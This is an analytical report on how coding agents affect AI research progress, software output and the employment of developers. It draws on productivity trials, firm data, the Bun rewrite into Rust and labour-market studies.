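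A weak loop also gives little protection against a chip shortage. In the formula, progress is proportional to e, the contribution of growth in chips and staff. If e halves and r stays at 0.4, progress eventually halves too. r would have to rise to 0.7 to make up for the loss. Better agents could raise it that much, especially if they find ways to learn more from each experiment, but anyone who forecasts undiminished progress through such a shortage has to assume that the loop will strengthen.

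If METR is wrong about the cause, and Anthropic's progress doubled mainly because it hired people and bought more chips for research, the gains can continue as long as the company can keep increasing those inputs fast enough. Limits on spending and electricity would then constrain Anthropic more. Even if the whole acceleration disappeared, progress on Anthropic's index would only return to its pace before October 2025. By METR's central estimate, that is more than half the recent pace, so the drop would not count as a stall.

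If the doubling is mostly due to catching up or to one large training run, the case for an imminent takeoff is much weaker, but the older trend remains. Time horizons were already growing quickly in 2024 and early 2025, before AI was, in METR's view, contributing much to Anthropic's acceleration. Progress could continue without the feedback loop if the other sources of improvement last long enough.

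METR could be right about checkable tasks even if progress on other work has hardly sped up. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow abilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from abilities that are valuable across the economy. In that case, researchers could use agents to make the next model better at fixing well-described bugs, and that model could speed up the same kind of research again, but programmers would still have to find out what their customers want.

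## What coding agents change in software output

An employer gains from a coding agent only if it leads to more or better software. Fast bug fixes and the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic don't guarantee that, because people still have to review code, release it and find users for it. Studies of programmers and firms outside the AI companies show large increases in the amount of code but much smaller increases in finished software.

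### A trial in which AI slowed people down

The best-known trial tested tools that are now well out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR asked 16 programmers to list real jobs from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers predicted how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could use another tool or none.

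Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues said that AI might speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable systems might help even these programmers.

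The 19% figure is little evidence about the agents of late 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement still matters because many newer estimates rely on self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports their answers as 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value rather than speed because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to chart her data in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but the chart may not be worth two days of her time.

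### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning group took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR (2026) published these results in February but called them unreliable because it thought the true gains were probably larger.

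The trial required people to do about half their jobs without AI, and a growing number refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some jobs because they didn't want to do them by hand. One programmer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

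A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers leave out the jobs it speeds up most. Suppose a hypothetical programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI shortens six of them by 10% and four by 80%. If she submits only the first six, the trial measures a time saving of 10%, while her saving across all ten is 38%.

Some programmers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to report how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second option would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR could also give everyone the same preset tasks, but this would make the work less realistic.

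### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Records of agent sessions are easier to collect, and nobody has to give up AI to produce them. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. A model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another.

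METR considers these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain. When METR checked 34 of the model's time estimates, they were usually longer than people's. The estimates were also for a general engineer, while the staff mostly did work they specialised in and could have done faster. The method may also undercount human time, since 20 minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing can add nothing to the total.

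The biggest problem with using time savings to measure output may be that they include work nobody would have done by hand. One staff member checked eight pull requests, and those that would not have existed without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight manually. If that work were worth nothing, a fourfold time saving would mean only 2.1 times as much valuable work.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours working with Claude Code at four times her usual speed and four hours in meetings. She does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain. That calculation assumes the extra code is useful without extra meetings. If every change needs a discussion and a review, she can't finish four times as many changes unless the discussions and reviews also speed up.

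### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, makes the same point about a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes five times faster, the remaining time is 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68 of the original, so the whole becomes 1.47 times faster. Speeding up half of the other work has a larger effect than making the coding faster still:

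| Speed of coding | Other work unchanged | Half of the other work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 5 times faster | 1.47 | 1.89 |
| 10 times faster | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Instant | 1.67 | 2.22 |

For such an employer, going from five to ten times faster at coding adds only about 6% to total output if nothing else changes, so further progress in agents' coding speed would do little. The overall gain is smaller if AI creates work elsewhere. For example, if checking the agent's code adds 10% of the original working time, a fivefold speedup in coding makes the whole job only 1.28 times faster.

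### More code at 718 firms, but little more finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, look for such a bottleneck in records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer over security checks and legal approval. Chen and Stratton compare changes in output at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, works if output would have changed similarly in both groups without the tools.

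After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants, which suggest code as the programmer types, had much smaller effects. Chen and Stratton also counted completed tasks and projects in Jira, a program that firms use to track work. The increase in these was small and not statistically significant, and the data rule out one larger than 12%. The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a gain in output, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this using a model trained to predict how long each task would take.

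Dividing the 12% ceiling by the 30% increase in code gives a pass-through of at most about 40%. It could be this low even if the extra code is good. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes 1.3 times faster, output rises by only 10% under the formula above. The evidence for a review bottleneck is instead that, after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

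Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment. Their estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce and 13.8% in its number of engineers after it adopted agents. The limit for engineers is loose, since a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 without exceeding it. The comparison between firms with and without agents would also miss any hiring cuts that both groups made at the same time, for instance because they expected AI to improve.

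### A company that tried to double its output

A mid-sized software company got much more out of its agents, at least by its own measure, merged pull requests per person. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double that number within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

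Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output typically rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate, which compares developers only with coworkers in the same month and puts the gain at April's level of use at 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly count some of AI's growing effect as a general trend over time. No one assigned the tools at random, so the data can't fully establish how much of the increase AI caused.

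The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target for pull requests encourages people to split their work into smaller ones. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. So developers probably produced more code, though He and colleagues couldn't measure the value of that code. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

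AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on projects that were ten years old on average. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

He and colleagues also tested whether output jumped when new models came out, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They found as large an effect at an invented release date in August as at the real ones, so the test can't distinguish the effect of better models from that of growing use. The sudden change that many programmers remember from that autumn may have happened at this company too, but it doesn't stand out in the company's output.

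Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%.

The company doubled its count partly by changing the part of the work that the simple formula treats as fixed. The doubling doesn't show that the company finished twice as many features or products. The firms Chen and Stratton studied also merged more code, but they didn't complete significantly more projects. Few firms are as keen on AI as this company.

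### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the extra code further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI too. The matching also reduces a common problem in such studies, which is that people often try a new tool just as they begin a busy period. With all three generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, output changed as follows:

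| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, was up 180%, but releases were up only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with effort at the new one. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and effort at the new stage stays the same, the new stage's output is multiplied by

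[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the new stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that input can replace human effort at the new stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

With an assumed θ of 0.5, multiplying the input by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited supply of input would raise it by only 26%. If σ were 1, the same 2.8-fold increase would raise output by 67%, and output could keep growing without limit as input increased. So if the estimate of σ is right and people continue to do the later stages as they do now, further improvements in code-writing alone will add little more output.

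A CircleCI analysis, reported by O'Reilly, shows a similar pattern. Activity on CircleCI's service, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, rose 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of its code fell 7%. A few very active teams could account for much of the rise, so the two figures don't show that extra code usually goes to waste.

Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share don't reach even a modest number of users. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which can be worth building for a single customer.

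### Bun in eleven days

In May 2026, Bun, a large piece of software that runs JavaScript programs, went through almost the whole process in eleven days. Claude Code is one of the products that use Bun. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written Bun in the language Zig and was tired of fixing crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines.

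He spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and this produced a written guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. Within two minutes, copies of Claude working in the same folder were interfering with one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible and split the work between four folders. Eventually 64 copies worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning. These reviewers caught, for example, a change that the compiler had accepted but that would have released the same memory twice.

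According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. To check that the new version behaved like the old one, Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript and test Bun from the outside, so they work whichever language Bun is written in. Willison (2026) notes that this let them serve as a standard the new version had to meet.

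Nobody could have carefully read more than a million new lines of code in eleven days. The tests replaced much of that review, and the old program's behavior defined nearly everything the new one should do. Someone building a new feature has neither advantage, because a person must first work out what the feature should do and then write tests for it or check an agent's tests.

The new version also reached users. Sumner reports that Claude Code switched to it in June, and Willison supports this by reporting an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. But Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model and knew the code better than anyone. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year to do the port by hand, which he had already ruled out. The port would therefore not otherwise have been written, and its value depends on how many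 crashes it prevents rather than on the labor saved.

### Whether agents can take over the review

If people must keep reviewing most code, output will grow much more slowly than coding speed. The best evidence that they don't have to comes from the company that He and colleagues followed, which moved much of its reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. After merging AI-written code, developers also weren't noticeably more likely to start fixing bugs than to start on new features.

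These are rough measures of quality, since code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for a year. He and colleagues consider the figures evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out a slow one. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others between the first human review and merging. So agents have not made human review easier at this company, even if they have made it less common.

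Open-source projects have been slower to give up human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 AI-related projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among the most automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the paper, the review rate fell below 30% in the full sample. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so they may have been less inclined to seek reviews to begin with.

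When colleagues review code, they catch faults and also learn how the code works, which they need to know when they plan the next change or deal with a failure at night. An AI reviewer can find a memory error without helping anyone on the team understand the program. That understanding matters less if agents do all later maintenance, but a team that relies on that may find it hard to take over again if the agents get stuck.

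Past technology gives some reason to think the bottleneck will ease. He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms reorganised their work and trained their staff. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for only a short time. Newer tools also take on more of the process. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while agents that work unattended can submit a whole pull request, leaving people fewer stages to do.

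Firms could test AI review by sending a random sample of the changes it approves to experienced engineers and counting the serious faults they find. Human reviewers miss faults too, so a fair test would also give the engineers a sample of changes that only people had approved. If AI review did as well as human review, firms could speed up some of the 60% of work that the formula holds fixed, and software output could rise considerably even if the models stopped improving.

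## Employment of software developers so far

By early 2026 the United States had more software developers than ever, but employers were hiring fewer young people into similar jobs, so hiring of junior developers had probably fallen. Economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how easily language models could automate an occupation's tasks, and divides them into five groups.

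After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The 19% gap compares employment in more and less exposed jobs, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 had more exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, for a total of 98. A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers the first number and raises the second, so the gap can widen quickly while total youth employment hardly changes. The gap also comes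 from less hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them.

The timing doesn't fit the recent gains in coding agents very well. The gap had already reached 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about 0.47 points a month until then and 0.36 points a month afterwards. Employers may react slowly, but these figures show no acceleration after the November 2025 releases.

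The gap also hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so it reflects office work in general, including customer service, and is weak evidence about coding agents. IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) cites Stanford research in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% after 2024.

### Remote work and other explanations

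The main rival explanation is remote work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues showing that remote work makes junior employees more expensive to train. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports a New York Fed finding that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for remote roles.

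Many exposed jobs can be done from home, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjustment | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
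| All three | 8 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. A gap also appears among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the disagreement may come from differences in the data.

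The adjustment for education is harder to interpret. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left graduates worse prepared, the adjustment is appropriate and the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate with the available data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

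A correction after the pandemic boom explains less of the decline. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and they had occurred by November 2022.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey (2.2 points), than in the ADP records (13.2 points). According to the team's own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for programmers. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also found a decline in government payroll data. Employment of 22-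 to 24-year-olds in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

The New York Fed analysis that OPB describes also found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. This is evidence against the idea that AI has left large numbers of graduates without any work. AI could still have led employers to hire fewer beginners in exposed occupations, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not counted as unemployed.

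### Hiring of junior developers

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) finds that after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior ones. The drop was larger than in related technical occupations.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI tools themselves reduce hiring. It covers 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub Enterprise, a code-management service. To estimate the effect of GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, Raymond and Dillon use the dates when firms were due to review their GitHub contracts. These dates were fixed before Copilot's launch, and a review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with those that didn't would be misleading, because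 the buyers had already been growing and had 1.8% more software engineers after adopting it.

A review raised the chance that a firm had Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points and lowered technical hiring by about 8% on average. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop came from the fifth of firms that bought it because of the review, and hiring at those firms fell by 36% (95% interval 3% to 65%). Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while hiring of juniors in systems and infrastructure did not change. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures.

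A drop of 36% is surprisingly large, because the data end in June 2025, when Copilot was mostly an assistant that suggested code and answered questions. Chen and Stratton found that such assistants changed output much less than agents did. The true drop may be near the low end of the interval, or managers may have hired less because they expected the tools to improve.

The result is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant change in employment. If a firm normally replaces 15% of its engineers each year (an invented figure), hiring 36% fewer would shrink its engineering staff by about 5% in the first year, and Chen and Stratton could rule out only falls of more than 13.8%.

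### The total number of developers

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out.

Growth may still have been slower than it would have been without AI. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study, find that employment in programming-heavy occupations has kept growing, but much more slowly since ChatGPT's release. They show that a slowdown in the industries that employ coders doesn't explain this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, put the study's estimate of the slowdown at about 3 percentage points a year. After three years at that rate, employment would be roughly 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it had never fallen. The study's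 method can't measure self-employment, so some of the shortfall may be coders who started their own businesses.

Someone who looks only at employment of computer programmers could easily mistake a change in the kind of work for a decline in the whole profession. US statistics count programmers, who write code to a specification, separately from software developers, who design systems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035 and employment of developers to keep growing.

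Job postings have partly recovered while agents have improved. IBTimes Australia reports that Indeed's index of US software postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and had risen to 78.1 by October 2026. Most of the fall came before coding agents were widely used, and postings rose by 28% in the 17 months after the low. This rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents are already sharply reducing demand for developers, though the figures don't show that agents caused it.

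Large technology companies have also cut hiring more for beginners than for everyone else. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that these companies' engineering hiring had fallen by 11% since 2019, compared with 25% for all their hiring, according to IT Brew's *'AI code apocalypse' hasn't hit engineers as hard*. Their hiring of new graduates had fallen by 65%.

### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

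Employers cited AI as a reason for 121,401 job cuts announced in the United States from January to October 2026, about 20% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count relies on the reasons employers gave and covers every industry, not only software. The monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October even though coding agents did not get worse over the summer, so it does not closely track their abilities.

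Narayanan and Kapoor examined three prominent layoffs. Block's Jack Dorsey cited the better models of late 2025 when he cut more than 4,000 jobs, but the company had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who left said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". Snap's chief executive gave AI as the main reason for laying off about 1,000 people in April, but an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and 150 of the lost jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered many kinds of work. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

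Executives also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI already in use. The cuts made in anticipation reflect forecasts about AI more than its abilities, and some of these companies may have to hire again if the forecasts prove wrong.

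Official notices suggest an even smaller role for AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether technology was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers, or about 0.2%. That is roughly a hundredth of the share in Challenger's count. Challenger's figure is probably too high, because chief executives who blame AI can appear forward-looking to investors. New York's is probably too low, because companies gain nothing by reporting technology as a cause and may invite questions if they do.

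### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better agents won't lead to mass layoffs later. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering a product that people have tested and can answer for. AI has greatly sped up the middle layer. The other two depend on a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers, which engineers still need time to acquire.

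One study found that earlier surveys put the share of time developers spend coding at between 9% and 61%. Demirer and colleagues found that AI has led to far more code but only 30% more releases. Some use these findings to argue that if implementation is already fast, making it instant would change little, so further gains in capability won't do much to replace engineers.

The best reply is that agents may also take over part of deciding and delivering. In the earlier example, where coding takes 40% of the time, instant coding makes a team only 1.67 times as productive. If agents then halve the time needed for everything else, the team's productivity doubles to 3.3 times its original level, a larger gain than from automating all the coding.

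Agents have begun to do some of this work. The company that He and colleagues followed moved much of its code review to AI, and the Bun rewrite relied mostly on tests and AI reviewers. There is less evidence of agents deciding what to build, which requires information that may exist only in a customer's head.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the simpler ones, because making a decision well gives a company no advantage once every company can delegate it to AI. This explains why human judgement would stay valuable, but not why companies would need as many people to exercise it. One product manager with a dozen agents might make all the decisions that now occupy a team.

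They also argue that society can use laws and professional norms to require that people remain accountable, even if the technical barriers disappear. That could preserve many jobs in banking or medical software, where mistakes can do serious damage and regulators already demand human oversight. It offers less protection to developers at companies that make games or internal tools. Their case for human checking also rests partly on today's AI being too unreliable to trust with critical code, which better models could change.

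Their argument therefore holds up well for current agents, but it gives less reason to expect that employment will be safe no matter how capable agents become.

### Whether cheaper software creates enough work

Developers can become more productive without employment falling if customers buy enough additional software. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 2%.

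If each developer produces g times as much software and the price falls to 1/g of its old level, customers buy g^ε times as much, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The number of developers is then multiplied by g^(ε − 1), so employment grows if ε is above 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and falls if it is below 1.

In practice the price falls less than that, because software companies also pay for sales staff, offices and computing. If developers' labour makes up a share s of the cost, and the companies pass on all their savings, the price falls to (1 − s) + s/g of its old level. With an assumed share of 60%, employment holds only at these elasticities:

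| Output per developer | Fall in price | Price elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20% | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 30% | 1.9 |
| 4 times | 45% | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 54% | 3.0 |

The requirement rises because each further gain in productivity lowers the price by less, while the number of developers needed for a given amount of software keeps falling in proportion. Fees for running the agents would raise the requirement further.

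Demand for software has so far grown faster than developers' productivity. Bessen estimates that US software output, adjusted for price changes, has been growing by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. The difference between 9.3% and 6.0% implies that the number of developers is growing by about 3% a year.

But these figures alone don't determine the elasticity, because people also bought more software for reasons other than price, such as the spread of smartphones. Suppose that prices fall as fast as output per developer rises. If lower prices explain all of the growth in output, the elasticity is 9.3/6.0, or about 1.55, and faster productivity growth creates jobs. If demand would have grown by 5% a year at constant prices (an invented figure), the elasticity is only 0.72, and employment falls once output per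 developer grows by more than about 18% a year, three times the recent rate.

The 30% increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured equals only about 19 months of growth at 18% a year. So even with the lower elasticity, productivity would have to keep rising quickly after that to cause a lasting fall in employment.

Demand can also stop growing much when prices fall. In Bessen's example of textiles, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a piece of cloth during the 19th century. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer raised sales much.

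Some consumer software may be close to that point, since people have limited time for apps. Narayanan and Kapoor see much more room for growth in business software, which can automate processes that people still do by hand. Most software engineers already work outside the software industry, so this part of the market matters more for employment. Specialists in law or accounting might write some of the new programs themselves with an agent's help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will replace many engineers, because earlier languages such as COBOL raised the same hope and professionals still did the work.

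### Effects that don't depend on better agents

Junior hiring could fall further even if models stopped improving. Companies are still adopting existing tools, and Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that the assistants of 2023 to 2025 were enough to make some firms hire fewer beginners. Strong demand for software may not help beginners much if employers meet it by having experienced developers supervise agents.

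But a drop in junior hiring would take a long time to reduce total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among them lowers the total by less than 2%. If young developers are a similar share of their profession, less than a year of growth at Bessen's rates would offset the loss.

Total employment of developers is unlikely to fall soon unless employers also need fewer experienced developers. Unless demand for software weakens, that would probably require agents that can find out what customers want and check finished work well enough for a company to take responsibility for it. Employers don't yet seem to be preparing for that. A report by Indeed and Glassdoor found that postings for senior staff had risen by 19% since January 2022, apparently across all occupations, while postings for entry-level staff had fallen by about 4%.

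## The prediction that progress will not stall before software jobs are affected

Some of the most confident forecasts of job losses come from people who build AI or invest in it. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) says the debate about whether AI is "hitting a wall" is over. He repeats a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Shumer himself thinks AI could be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026, although the effects would take longer to spread.

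Other statements from AI companies concern the technology rather than jobs. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes to mean systems that could do virtually all AI research without human help. The Random Archivist's *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, on an earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai predicted that AI would speed up Google's development further over the next 12 months. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model Brin was discussing, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

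### From one programmer's job to everyone's

The meaning of "affected" changes over the course of Shumer's essay. He starts with his own work, saying that he describes an app, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. In this mildest sense, developers do different work but keep their jobs, and it is the only one of his three claims that describes something he has seen. He then cites Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, and ends by saying that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term.

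Lee tested that first claim by interviewing programmers and their managers, and found that agents don't consistently turn a single prompt into ready-to-use software. One programmer, Jim Muller, a former Google manager who now writes software for two small companies, compared Claude Code to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer" but said it had dramatically increased his productivity. Lee's interviews show that Shumer's experience was not typical in early 2026, but they can't establish what agents will do later, and Lee writes that he doesn't know how soon AI will automate other professions. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt*, also accept that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but they reject Shumer's other conclusions.

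Shumer made one prediction with a deadline, that AI will do a task nearly perfectly within six months of when it "even kind of works". OpenAI's records provide a rough test. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in the seven months to October 2026, but only to 46%. Results on SWE-Bench Pro fit the prediction better, with the best score more than tripling in eight months.

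### The best argument against an early stall

A stronger case than Shumer's is that agents have improved through reinforcement learning, longer runs, better algorithms and AI's help with research, and several of these would have to stop producing gains soon for progress to stall. Even then, software jobs could be affected, because employers haven't yet made full use of the agents they have, and engineers could keep improving harnesses after the models stopped getting better.

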